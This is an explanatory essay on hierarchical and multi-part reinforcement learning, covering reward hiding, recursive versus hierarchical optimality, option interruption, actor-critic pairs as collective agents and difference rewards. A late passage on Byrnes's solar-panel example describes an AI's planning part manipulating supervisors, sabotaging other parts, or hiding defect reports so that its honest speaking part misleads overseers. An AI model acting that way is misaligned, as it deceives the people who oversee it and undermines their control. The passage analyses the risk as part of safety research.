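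*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) separates the levels more sharply. A manager sets tasks for sub-managers, which can set smaller tasks for sub-managers of their own. Under Dayan and Hinton's principle of *reward hiding*, a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out its instructions, whether or not this serves the level above the manager. A sub-manager that reaches a badly chosen subgoal still receives its reward, and the manager has to learn to choose better. Dayan and Hinton intend this process to continue until the whole system satisfies the highest manager's goal. Dietterich objects that their learning algorithm suits only a specific kind of problem and doesn't converge to any well-defined optimal policy.

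### Two standards of optimality

A hierarchy limits what an agent can do, so it may rule out the best policy for a task. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the most reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be poor. Sutton and colleagues tested an agent in a building with four rooms, where a third of its moves went in the wrong direction. Each option took the agent to one of the hallways between the rooms. When the goal was in the middle of a room, no option led there, so the best available policy was to run between hallways until a stray move landed on the goal. Adding ordinary one-step moves to the options removes this limit, but it gives the agent more choices and may slow its learning.

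Recursive optimality is a weaker standard, but Dietterich accepts it because it lets a module learn its subtask without considering why another module might call it. The taxi can learn once how to drive to a marked place, then use that skill for both fetching and delivering. It can also ignore a passenger's destination while fetching them, so it has fewer situations to learn about. Dietterich proves that MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, whereas Sutton and colleagues' method for choosing among fixed options reaches a hierarchically optimal one.

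### The two-room maze

Dietterich uses a small maze to show how the two standards differ. A robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal, G, in the right room. Two doors connect the rooms, and each move gives a reward of -1. The subtask Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room, and GotoGoal ends when it reaches G. Exit has a pseudo-reward of 0 for both doors, so its module learns to take the nearer one.

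G is two moves away from a robot that has just come through the upper door, and six moves away from one that has just come through the lower door. Suppose the robot can leave by the lower door in two moves or by the upper door in four:

| | Lower door | Upper door |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to leave the left room | 2 | 4 |
| Further moves to G | 6 | 2 |
| Total moves | 8 | 6 |
| Exit's return with pseudo-rewards of 0 | −2 | −4 |
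| Exit's return with pseudo-rewards of −6 and −2 | −8 | −6 |

With pseudo-rewards of 0, the robot leaves by the lower door and makes two unnecessary moves. The Exit module takes the shortest way out of the left room, and the GotoGoal module takes the shortest path from the door to G. Root can't correct the mistake because Exit is the only subtask it can call there. The policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

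Dietterich fixes this by setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one. Each number is the value of the rest of the task from that door, so Exit's module now minimises the length of the whole route. Only the difference between the two numbers matters, because the robot has to leave by one of the doors, so 0 and −4 would work just as well.

Ties can also affect the result. If the robot is equally far from both doors and both pseudo-rewards are 0, the doors have the same value for Exit's module, but choosing the lower one makes the whole route four moves longer. Dietterich's algorithm breaks ties in a fixed order so that it converges to a single policy. This order is arbitrary, so two systems with identical rewards could settle on routes of different lengths.

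Setting the pseudo-rewards correctly makes Exit harder to reuse. The values −2 and −6 depend on where G is, and if G were next to the lower door, they would send the robot the wrong way. The robot could no longer learn Exit independently of its larger task.

The right values may also be hard to find. Dietterich describes an earlier proposal by Dean and Lin, in which the system starts with guesses and corrects them using the values the hierarchy learns. This converges to a hierarchically optimal policy but requires solving the whole hierarchical problem repeatedly, which may be no faster than learning the task without a hierarchy.

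Another solution is to give Root a separate subtask for each door, so that it could learn from the task's own reward that the upper door is better. Dietterich notes that the problem doesn't arise if each subtask has only one end state, and that earlier researchers hadn't noticed it because they studied subtasks of this kind. A feudal manager would also do better if it could tell its sub-manager which door to use. But an upper level with more subtasks to choose from has more to learn, so the hierarchy saves less work.

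### What is the goal of a robot that loops forever?

A small change to the maze makes the result much worse. Dietterich lets the robot move west as well, and defines the right room's subtask in nearly the same way as the left room's. The right subtask now ends when the robot leaves the room or reaches G, and both count as success. Its module therefore learns to go to the nearest of G, the upper door and the lower door.

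A robot that has just come through the upper door is two moves from G but only one move from the left room, so it goes back. The left room's subtask then sends it through the door again, and this repeats forever. The robot fails in the same way from anywhere in the right room except a few positions near G. Each module completes its subtask in as few moves as possible, but the robot never reaches the goal.

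This behavior resembles the attractors that can trap Q-learning modules when they share control. Those modules get stuck because they overestimate the reward they will get from the combined system's actions. Here, the two room modules have correct values for their own subtasks, and Root has the correct reward because it learns from the task itself. But Root has no useful choice because every policy available to it loops.

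"Reach G" is a poor description of the robot's goal, because the robot loops forever even though walking from the upper door to G would give a higher return (−1.9 rather than −10, with a discount factor of 0.9). "Cross as many doorways as possible" fits the loop better, but it fails when the robot starts next to G. The robot then steps onto G and ends the task, whereas a robot trying to cross as many doorways as possible would avoid G.

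"Finish the current subtask as quickly as possible" correctly predicts what the robot does in both situations and what it will do if someone blocks a door, but it doesn't correspond to any consistent ranking of outcomes. The robot will give something up to get from the left room to the right room, and then give something up again to get back. We can remove the contradiction by counting the same room as a different outcome under each subtask, but this only restates the rules for switching between subtasks, as with the rabbit whose modules took turns. It is more accurate to say that each subtask has a goal but the robot as a whole does not.

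The agent in Sutton and colleagues' building also runs back and forth between doorways, and in a short video it could look the same as the agent in the maze. But its behaviour is a clumsy way of pursuing the goal. If someone moved the goal to a different room and let the agent learn again, it would start running between that room's hallways, where a stray move could land on the goal. In the maze, moving G around the right room makes no difference unless G becomes nearer than the doors.

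Dietterich fixes this by counting only G as success in the right room. He usually gives a subtask a pseudo-reward of 0 for ending in a desired state and a large penalty, such as −100, for ending anywhere else. This worked well in the tasks he tested, but such mistakes can be hard to avoid in more complex ones.

A hierarchy that works well can also seem incoherent to someone who doesn't know which subtask is running. Sutton and colleagues point out that an option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may require different actions in the same intermediate state. An observer who recorded only the positions of the arm and the object would see the robot lift the object on one occasion and lower it from the same position on another. Unlike the looping robot, this robot may have a single purpose, such as moving objects from one table to another.

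### Finishing a subtask that is no longer worthwhile

A hierarchy can also perform badly even when every subtask is sensible. If something unexpected happens, a different subtask may become better, but in the usual design the upper level can't choose again until the current one ends. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate two resulting losses. *Execution suboptimality* is the loss from finishing a subtask that is no longer worthwhile. *Policy suboptimality* is the loss from training the upper level on the assumption that every subtask must be finished.

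They demonstrate both in a grid with a block of obstacles in the middle. The agent starts at the bottom, near the right side, and has to reach the top-left corner. It can go up a corridor on the left or one on the right, and each move carries a penalty of 1. The upper level chooses between subgoals exactly five moves away, and the lower level takes the shortest path to the chosen subgoal.

Chance affects both routes. When the agent arrives at the bottom-left corner, there is a 50% chance that it is carried two cells up the left corridor. At the bottom-right corner, there is a 50% chance that it is carried all the way to the top of the right corridor. The average returns are:

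| | Finishes every subtask | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Upper level trained to finish subtasks | −12 | −11 |
| Upper level trained to choose again | −14 | −8 |

An upper level trained to finish subtasks goes left. Its first subgoal is one cell above the bottom-left corner, five moves from the start. The whole route takes 12 moves without the lucky jump. If the jump happens, the agent lands one cell past its subgoal after four moves. If it has to finish the subtask, it goes back down one cell and then up seven, so the total is still 12. If it can choose again, it continues upwards from where it landed and takes 10 moves in total, which brings the average down to 11.

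An upper level trained to choose again at every step goes right instead. The bottom-right corner is one move away, and the goal is five moves from the top of the right corridor. If the jump doesn't happen, the agent steps up one cell and back down to try again. Each retry takes two moves, and the agent needs one retry on average, so the average total is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 moves.

The same upper level does badly if it has to finish its subtasks. Its first subgoal is halfway up the right corridor. If the agent jumps to the top, it walks four cells back down to the subgoal, then returns to the top and continues to the goal. The agent makes 14 moves in total whether or not it jumps.

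The usual design therefore falls four moves short of the best return. Choosing again at every step recovers one of them, and training the system to choose this way recovers the other three. Sutton and colleagues had already proposed interrupting an option whenever switching to a new one has a higher value than continuing, and proved that this can't make the policy worse. Liu and Jing say that Sutton and colleagues identified the loss from execution but overlooked the loss from training.

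The upper level's reward and the subtasks are the same in all four cases, but the task's reward explains more of the agent's behaviour when the upper level can choose again at every step. When the agent goes back down the left corridor to reach a subgoal it has already passed, only the subtask's reward explains the move. However, choosing again wouldn't help the robot in the two-room maze, because Root has only one subtask to choose from in each room.

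### When choosing again can do harm

Liu and Jing prove that in a two-level hierarchy, if the upper level's policy is the best one for finishing subtasks, letting the upper level choose a subtask again at every step never lowers its return, because it can always choose the current one.

This reasoning can fail with three levels. A delivery robot's top level might be rewarded for speed and call a subtask for getting to the third floor. The middle level, which handles that subtask, is rewarded for saving battery. The lift doesn't stop at the ground floor, so the middle level calls a subtask for climbing the stairs. On the first floor, the lift becomes available, and it uses less battery than the stairs but takes longer. If the robot finishes its current subtask, it continues up the stairs, which the top level's reward favours. If the top level has to choose again on the first floor, it can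 only call the subtask for getting to the third floor, and the middle level then chooses the lift.

Liu and Jing's *compatibility condition* rules out such cases. It requires that the hierarchy have only two levels, or that every subtask available to a lower level also be available to the top one. In the example, the top level could then call the stairs subtask directly. Without this condition, giving the top level more opportunities to choose can make the system worse at the top level's own task, as Liu and Jing show with a counterexample that has several levels.

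### Experiments with choosing again

Liu and Jing tested these ideas in a four-room grid similar to Sutton and colleagues' building. In one version, the agent's moves sometimes slipped to a random neighbouring cell. In another, the agent was sometimes moved to a random cell anywhere in the building. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal when such an event had a one in three chance of affecting a move:

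| Setting | Trained to finish, finishes | Trained to finish, chooses again | Trained to choose again, chooses again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slips, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Random relocation, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Random relocation, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Choosing again reduced the average number of steps in all twelve combinations of event type, probability and number of options, and training for it reduced the average further. Some of these averages come from widely varying results. The average of 41.8 steps, for example, has a standard deviation of 35.1 across ten policies.

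The agents in the last column still finished their options while gathering experience. Their values were estimated as if the upper level would choose again at every step, and it did so only in their final behaviour. Agents that chose again at every step from the start of training did much worse, because constant interruptions gave the options little chance to learn from complete attempts. Liu and Jing compare their method to Q-learning, which can learn the value of acting optimally while the agent explores by acting differently.

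They also tried freezing the options a quarter of the way through training, then retraining only the upper level. This produced longer routes than their main method in ten of the twelve combinations. They suggest that the retrained upper level called options in states where those options had had little practice. So a module that does its subtask well in the situations it trained in can still become a poor component when another module changes its policy.

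In simulated robotics, Liu and Jing used a method called HAC, in which the lower levels receive rewards for reaching subgoals. The only thing they changed was when the trained system could choose a new subgoal. For a four-legged robot navigating with random disturbances, the success rate rose from 49.1% to 72.1%, but in three other tasks it rose by only two or three percentage points. This fits the theory, since there is less reason to change subtasks when nothing unexpected happens. The results for a simulated running robot were weaker, because its average score rose by 0.5% with two options and 7.4% with eight, and both gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

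### Training subtasks on the task's own reward

If separate subtask rewards cause the trouble in the maze, an obvious alternative is not to have any. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, train the options, their rules for ending and the upper level together, without extra rewards or subgoals. A critic estimates the value of each action under each option by moving its estimate towards

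r + γ[(1 − β)C + βN]

Here r is the task's reward, β is the probability that the option ends in the next state, C is the value of continuing with the option, and N is the value of the best new option. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), which uses this design, notes that the reward directly affects only the critic. The options learn from the critic's estimates.

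In the two-room maze, this would automatically give Exit the right incentives. When the option ended just beyond a door, its estimate would include the value of the best next option there, which is −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one. Liu and Jing explain that an option trained on the task's reward receives the upper level's value for the state where it ends, while a subtask trained only to reach a subgoal receives zero when it ends. Training on the subgoal alone therefore doesn't favor end states that are better for the rest of the task.

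With option-critic, every part learns from the same reward, so the levels' goals don't conflict and the designer doesn't have to work out whether they combine into a single goal. Agents can still waste steps by committing to a subtask, however. Liu and Jing's four-room agents used option-critic and lost many steps by finishing options that were no longer worthwhile.

*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that options trained only to maximise the task's return tend to disappear over time, because ordinary actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally. If every option lasts only one step, the agent is just choosing actions and no longer has a useful hierarchy. One remedy is a *deliberation cost*, which requires a new option to be better than the current one by some margin before it can replace it. This keeps options running for longer,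 but it adds a preference that isn't in the task's reward, so the agent may continue with an option that is slightly worse than another.

Separate subtask rewards make it easier to keep skills distinct and reuse them. A robot trained to go through a particular door can learn that skill before it has completed any larger task, then use it in many of them. An option trained on one task's reward may instead learn to leave by the door that suits that task. Bacon and colleagues report that their options still helped with learning related tasks, so training on a task's reward doesn't rule out reuse, though it doesn't define in advance what each option should accomplish.

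Klissarov and colleagues describe this choice as part of a wider trade-off. Hierarchical agents typically give up some performance to learn from less experience, and a badly matched hierarchy can both slow learning and worsen the result. The researchers compare a hierarchy to a high-level programming language, which makes programs slower to run but much quicker to write. The time an agent spends discovering its own subtasks is worthwhile only if it can use them often enough afterwards.

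They also say that it is still unclear what makes a good hierarchy. Agents can now discover subtasks from their own experience, from recorded data or with the help of large language models. A language model can give feedback on an agent's behaviour or write a subtask's reward as computer code. This saves the designer work, but the resulting reward can repeat the mistake in the two-room maze. "Leave the room" is a reasonable subtask, and a program that rewards the robot equally for leaving by either door implements it correctly. But which door the robot should take still depends on how much the rest of the task is worth from each one.

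## Can parts with different rewards form one agent that pursues a third?

In an actor-critic pair, neither part's score is the task's reward, yet the pair acts to increase that reward. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use a single-step version of the pair in *Discovering Agents* to show that an analysis of the parts can easily miss what the whole pursues.

The actor chooses an action A, which affects the state S, which determines the reward R. The critic supplies a list Q that contains a predicted reward for each action. Their scores are

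Actor: Y = Q(A)

Critic: W = −(R − Y)²

Suppose the rabbit can stay in its burrow or go out to the clearing. It ends up with food 20% of the time if it stays and 70% of the time if it goes out. The reward is either 1 or 0, and the chance of a 1 is 0.9 with food and 0.1 without. The average rewards are therefore

Stay: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Go out: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The critic scores best on average by predicting these two numbers. The actor then goes out because 0.66 is the higher prediction. A single agent maximising the reward would also go out.

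### An incentive that neither part has alone

Kenton and colleagues identify agents by changing the rules of a system and checking what adapts. If someone makes the floor of a maze slippery and a mouse changes its route, the mouse's policy depends on how its moves affect its position. But if its position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the floor. The mouse therefore values its position only as a means of getting cheese.

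When applied to the actor-critic pair, this method finds two agents with different goals. Suppose food starts growing in the burrow, so that staying becomes the better choice. The critic's predictions change, but if someone holds them at 0.26 and 0.66, the actor keeps going out. The actor's policy therefore depends on the world only through the critic. The critic responds to the world, but its goal is to predict the reward accurately, whether the reward is high or low. Neither part alone seems to have a reason to get the rabbit fed.

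The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in 2019. In one apparently reasonable diagram of the system, the critic is the only agent and the actor is part of its environment. A standard method then looks for variables on a causal path from the agent's decision to its score. The critic's prediction affects its score without passing through the state or the reward, so the method implies that the system isn't trying to influence either. Kenton and colleagues say that this conclusion is wrong, and that the mistake is applying a single-agent method to a two-agent system. They suggest that a better method would capture the influence the two parts exert jointly.

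A similar problem can affect practical safety proposals. Recommendation systems may push people towards extreme views because people with such views click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, intended to remove any incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model is usually built from data on past users. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the model's predictions and then the recommender's policy. The policy would therefore adapt to how recommendations change people's opinions, even though the recommender is rewarded only for the clicks the model predicts. A model built in some other way might avoid this.

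### Treating the pair as one agent

Kenton and colleagues also drew a simpler diagram of the actor-critic pair, with a single agent that chooses actions to maximise the reward. They presented it as an accurate but less detailed description, and did not prove this. Jørgensen and colleagues prove it using *causal games*, which are causal models of situations where several agents make decisions.

A causal game of this kind has one layer for the events in a particular situation, such as the rabbit's action and its reward, and another for the rules behind those events, such as the chance of finding food in the clearing. Each part's policy is one of these rules. A part counts as an agent with a certain utility function if its policy meets a chosen standard of rationality however the other rules are set. The main standard is *best response*, which requires the policy to have the highest expected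 utility given all the other policies.

The next step is to write a simpler model and a translation between it and the detailed one. Each variable in the simpler model corresponds to one or more variables in the detailed model, and each detailed variable is used at most once. The translation covers both the variables' values and possible changes to the rules.

To test the simpler model, one changes a rule in the detailed model, works out what happens and translates the result. Translating the change first and then working out what happens in the simpler model must give the same probabilities. This must hold for every change that the translation covers, and when nothing is changed. If it does, the simpler model is a *mechanised abstraction* of the detailed one. It is a *strong* abstraction if every possible change to the simpler model has a counterpart in the detailed model. A group of parts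 forms a collective agent if a valid simpler model represents the group as a single agent.

For the actor-critic pair, the simpler model keeps the action, the state and the reward, and omits the critic and the two scores. Call the two actions 0 and 1, and the two states 0 and 1. Let s₀ and s₁ be the chances of reaching state 1 after each action, and r₀ and r₁ the chances of a reward in each state. A single agent that maximises the reward takes action 1 if

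s₁r₁ + (1 − s₁)r₀ > s₀r₁ + (1 − s₀)r₀

In the detailed model, the critic's predictions for the two actions are the two sides of this inequality, and the actor chooses the action with the higher prediction, so the two models agree for any values of the four numbers. This is Proposition 17 of Jørgensen and colleagues, which states that the simpler model is a strong mechanised abstraction and that its one agent has the reward as its utility. The missing incentive also reappears, because in the simpler model the state lies on the path from the agent's action to its reward.

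The result depends on the critic's predictions. The critic is scored only on the action that the actor takes, so a wrong prediction for the other action doesn't lower its score. Suppose the critic predicts 0.26 for staying and 0.1 for going out. The actor stays, the critic's prediction for staying is accurate, and neither can improve its score by changing its own policy, so the rabbit keeps taking the worse action. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this case by giving their critic accurate predictions for both actions. A real critic would have to learn these predictions from the actor's exploration.

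The critic also has to treat the actor's policy as fixed. Even with accurate predictions, its average squared error is 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.19 when the rabbit stays at home and 0.66 × 0.34 ≈ 0.22 when it goes out. A critic that took the actor's reaction into account would lower its error by keeping the rabbit at home, so it would give a falsely low prediction for going out. The pair would then no longer maximise the reward.

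The translation doesn't cover changes to the critic, because the simpler model has no critic. The pair pursues the reward only while the critic can keep adjusting its predictions. If someone froze those predictions before food started growing in the burrow, the rabbit would keep going out.

### A shared reward is not enough

If parts with different rewards can form one agent, one might expect parts with the same reward to do so automatically. Jørgensen and colleagues give a counterexample with two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff:

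| | Second agent chooses 0 | Second agent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can also both settle on 0, because either one would reduce the payoff to 0 by switching alone. The single-agent model rules out an outcome that can occur, so it fails the test.

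The pair does pass if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Each then expects a payoff of 1 from choosing 0 and 2 from choosing 1, so both choose 1. Whether the parts form one agent therefore depends on how they reason about each other as well as on their rewards.

These models also describe only policies that have settled. Jørgensen and colleagues note that learners training alongside each other can cycle through policies without settling, and their definition doesn't cover what such a group is pursuing while it cycles.

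### When the parts can't adapt

Proposition 16 of Jørgensen and colleagues gives conditions under which a group can't be a non-trivial agent, meaning one whose policy depends on the rules around it. The simpler model has to be a strong abstraction, and two more conditions have to hold:

- Each part that makes up the group's decision has a fixed policy, which stays the same however the other rules change.
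- The translation keeps different observations separate, so that no two detailed situations in which the group decides become the same situation in the simpler model.

The proof takes any two settings of the rules in the simpler model. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting corresponds to changes in the detailed model. The parts have fixed policies, so they react to any given observation the same way under both settings. The translation preserves the observations, so the group as a whole does too, which means its policy doesn't depend on the rules around it.

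Without the condition on observations, a group of modules could appear to adapt when it hasn't. Suppose the group always runs from wolves and always ignores sheep, but the simpler model records only "animal nearby". Replacing some of the sheep with wolves makes the group run from animals more often, so its policy seems to have adapted even though none of the modules has changed.

Systems that have finished training often have fixed policies. The rabbit's modules could stop learning and still turn back whenever they detected the wolf, because a fixed policy can respond to observations. But if the wolf then became harmless, the modules would keep avoiding it. If the wolf had been harmless during training, they would have learned a different policy. Whether such a system counts as an agent therefore depends on whether the change happens during training or afterward.

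Jørgensen and colleagues hope results like this could help show that AI systems meant to check each other aren't jointly pursuing some other goal. For now, the theorem covers only parts that don't adapt, but many of the systems people worry about do adapt.

### Countries as agents

Few groups will match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group can come. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

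aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d differ from person to person. Citizens therefore benefit from some pollution at home and suffer from pollution everywhere. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences by lowering a by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

In the simpler model, each country is one agent whose utility has the same form, with its own values A, B and D. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the country's best level of pollution:

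q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in A/B for each country. It trained on 1,000 sets of changes and then had to predict pollution for 500 new ones. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before any change. The table gives the average errors, added up over the five countries:

| Voting rule | Reduction in error | Baseline | Countries as agents |
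|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the pollution level that maximizes their total utility. The sum of utilities of the form aq − bq² − dQ² has the same form, so each country is exactly a collective agent by construction. The remaining 5% of the error comes from estimating the translation, and this row mainly tests whether the network can learn that translation.

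The median rule is more informative because the median voter can be a different person after each change, so a single utility function might not fit the country's choices. One still fit well, probably in part because the simulation drew all the citizens' preferences from the same fairly narrow ranges, which keeps the median voter close to the average one.

Under the random dictator rule, one citizen chosen at random decides for the whole country. Each possible dictator has consistent preferences, but a different one may be in charge each time. The country's pollution is partly random as a result, so any model that predicts a single number will make large errors, and the baseline's error was also much larger than under the other rules. This result fits the idea that the country has no stable goal of its own, but unpredictability alone could also explain it.

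Several assumptions favour the agent model. The model uses the same formula for countries as for citizens and assumes that the changes affect A/B but not D/B, which is known to be true only for the first voting rule. The baseline ignores the changes, so it is easy to beat. A stricter comparison would use a network that predicts pollution directly, without treating countries as agents. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism.

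### Giving parts opposite rewards on purpose

The actor and critic need different scores to work. Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, argues that such differences are common in brains and that AI designers should sometimes build them in on purpose. The essay responds to *Reward Is Enough*, in which David Silver, Richard Sutton and others argued that maximising a reward could be enough to produce intelligence.

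Byrnes's main example is a young songbird whose brain has a built-in mechanism that judges how good its song sounds. To improve the song, the brain should reward better singing. But the bird also has to divide its time between practice and foraging. For that decision, the brain should reward practice more the worse the song sounds, because that is when practice matters most.

Suppose the quality of a bird's song starts at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and rises by 0.1 with each practice session, while a session of foraging is always worth 0.25. If the reward for practising is the song's quality, the first session is worth only 0.1, so a bird that compares immediate rewards will forage instead and never learn to sing. If the reward is 1 minus the quality, the bird will practise, but the part of its brain that controls its voice will learn to sing badly.

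With separate rewards, the part that controls the voice is rewarded with the song's quality, and the part that allocates time receives 1 minus that quality for each practice session. The bird practises until the quality reaches 0.8, when another session would earn only 0.2, and then goes foraging. The best short description of its goal is "learn to sing well, then do other things", which differs from both parts' rewards. The part that allocates time would benefit if the song stayed bad, but this does no harm because that part doesn't control the voice.

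Byrnes considers several ways a bird could learn to sing with a single reward. Rewarding improvement instead of quality would discourage a bird that improves slowly but should keep practising. Rewarding the bird for wanting to sing well would require it to have that concept, and its genes to locate the concept in its brain. Making the bird remember practice as more rewarding than it was would probably have side effects.

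A commenter on the essay objected that a capable learner could manage with one reward, because the bird could notice that its song improves with each session and infer that practice will bring more reward later. The invented numbers partly support this. With a discount factor of 0.9, practising forever is worth about 6.5 in song quality, while foraging forever is worth only 2.5. But this bird would never stop practising, because each session is worth at least as much as the one before. Reducing the reward for quality doesn't fix this, because if practice is worthwhile for a bird that sings badly, it is even more worthwhile once the bird sings well.

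Byrnes replied that for any motivation, some single reward could probably produce it in principle, but that people might not be able to compute that reward in practice. The commenter later withdrew most of the objection and agreed.

The biological evidence is much stronger for the signal that rewards singing well than for the one that makes practice more rewarding when the song is bad. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute reports that when young zebra finches practise, dopamine (a chemical that signals reward in the brain) rises if the song comes closer to the adult version and falls if it is less close. This matches the signal for singing well. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found another dopamine signal in adult finches, at the start of each repeated unit of song. They suppressed dopamine for a tenth of a second at a time while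 the birds sang. The song deteriorated in seven of the ten birds whose dopamine was suppressed near the start or end of a unit, but in only one of the seven whose dopamine was suppressed in the middle.

The birds whose songs deteriorated didn't sing any more or less than before. If worse singing made practice more rewarding, they would probably have practised more. The result doesn't support Byrnes's idea, but it isn't a fair test of it, because the birds were adults and the experiment had disturbed the dopamine system itself.

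Byrnes's account of the biology comes from an earlier essay, *Big picture of phasic dopamine*. In 2023 Byrnes added a notice to that essay saying it contained important errors, mainly about how the brain implements the general picture. The argument about rewards doesn't depend on those details, because a designer choosing rewards for an artificial bird would face the same conflict even if real birds solve the problem differently.

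### Why predictions need a separate reward

Byrnes also imagines a camper, Ned, whose whole brain learns from one rule, which is to make bad experiences less likely. Ned hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he is less inclined to go camping, as intended. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. All three changes make frightening experiences less likely, but only the first reduces the danger.

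The same thing would happen to the actor-critic pair if both parts had the actor's score. The critic could maximise that score by predicting a reward of 1 for every action. The actor would then have no reason to prefer going out to staying. The pair would no longer pursue the reward, which shows that these parts work together because their scores differ.

Demski (2019), in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, argues that the division has a general cause. Learning to predict is straightforward because the outcome shows what the prediction should have been. Learning to act is harder because the learner doesn't find out what other actions would have earned, and it may not be able to tell which of its earlier actions led to a reward. It therefore has to learn to predict the value of its situation first, then use those predictions to improve its actions.

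Demski finds this solution unsatisfying because a system that maximises utility in one part and accuracy in another is "two different consequentialist agents". Practical needs should influence what the system predicts, but this influence could corrupt the predictions. Demski also doubts that such a system would be stable, since an agent that freed itself from the division between its parts would lose the structure that made it an agent.

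Byrnes disagrees about stability, arguing that a system can have parts with different goals and no incentive to change them. For example, someone who owns a copy of the chess program AlphaZero has no reason to make it share their goals, and most people would rather see accurately than see what they want to see. Byrnes limits this argument to parts that aren't powerful agents themselves, so it doesn't cover an extremely capable AlphaZero that pursued its own goals in the world.

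Another objection is that a system can learn to act without a separate predictor. In the discussion of Demski's essay, a commenter pointed to REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes all the actions before a reward more likely in proportion to the reward. Actions that didn't contribute to the reward get credit too, but these errors tend to cancel out over many repetitions. Demski first replied that the method works only if experience is divided into separate episodes, but then accepted that a version without episodes was a plausible counterexample. That version may still need the same situations to recur many times. A separate predictor therefore seems to speed up learning without being necessary for it.

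### Separate rewards for planning and speaking

Byrnes imagines a future AI system that is trying to invent a better solar panel. One part makes plans, and another chooses what to say to the system's supervisors. If both parts learn from the same reward, and that reward puts slightly too much weight on the solar panel, the system may choose its words to manipulate people into helping with the panel. Byrnes suggests giving the part that chooses words a separate reward, based only on clear and honest communication. The essay doesn't explain how to measure clarity or honesty. Byrnes accepts that a single reward would work if designers could specify it precisely enough, but doubts they will be able to.

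One commenter doubted that people could safely balance an AI's drives the way evolution balances an animal's. Evolution can adjust the balance over millions of birds in a fairly constant environment, whereas an AI's abilities and surroundings may change quickly. Even among humans, in a moderately new environment, some people freeze their credit cards in blocks of ice to stop themselves from spending. Byrnes replied that designers can't avoid the problem by building a unified system, because a monitoring program that inspects an AI is also a part with a different goal, and whether one counts it as inside or outside the AI is arbitrary.

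Byrnes agrees that the parts might learn to deceive or sabotage each other. Early in training, the planning part is too limited to undermine the others. Later, if all goes well, it will understand and accept the way the system is built. The danger is in between, when it can interfere and may still have a reason to. Byrnes would keep that period as short as possible by making interference difficult and establishing good motivations early. In the discussion, Byrnes also agreed that strong barriers between the planning and speaking parts would probably be better than giving the planner easy access to the speaking part.

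Barriers matter because separate rewards don't guarantee separate goals, as the actor-critic pair shows. Suppose the planner decides what information the speaking part receives, and learns that people cancel projects when they hear about defects. It may then stop passing on reports of defects. The speaking part would honestly report everything it received and earn a high reward, but the supervisors would still be misled in a way that served the solar panel project. Testing the speaking part alone for honesty wouldn't reveal this.

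## Can local rewards be designed so that each part's gain is the whole's gain?

The actor and critic both pursue the task's reward because their designer chose compatible scores. A general method for choosing such scores would be useful, especially where each part controls its own actions and no arbitrator weighs the parts' preferences. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, looked for one for networks in which a separate learner at each router directs traffic. They call a system *factored* when any change in one part's behaviour raises that part's reward if and only if it raises the reward of the whole. Recent work on language models calls nearly the same property *local-global alignment*.

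### Why rewards that add up are not enough

When each part chooses its own actions, a system can fail to be factored, meaning that a part's gain is not always the whole's gain, even if the parts' rewards add up to the total. Additive rewards were enough for Sarsa modules under shared control because their arbitrator maximised the sum.

Wolpert and Tumer illustrate this with Braess' paradox. Six drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, where each driver's delay is 10 times the number of drivers on it, and a wide road, where the delay is 50 plus the number of drivers on it. With three drivers on each route, everyone's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83. Then a new road opens that connects the two narrow roads, with a delay of 10 plus the number of drivers on it. The traffic settles with two drivers on each old route and two on the new road. Each narrow road now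 carries four drivers, and everyone's total delay rises to 92.

No driver can lower their own cost by changing routes alone. A driver who leaves the new road for an old route raises their own cost from 92 to 93, but lowers the total for all six drivers from 552 to 524. So even though the total is the sum of the drivers' costs, a change that lowers it can raise the cost of the driver who makes the change.

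### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer's solution, which they first proposed in 1999, is to reward each part for the difference it makes:

Dᵢ = G(everything that happened) − G(the same without part i)

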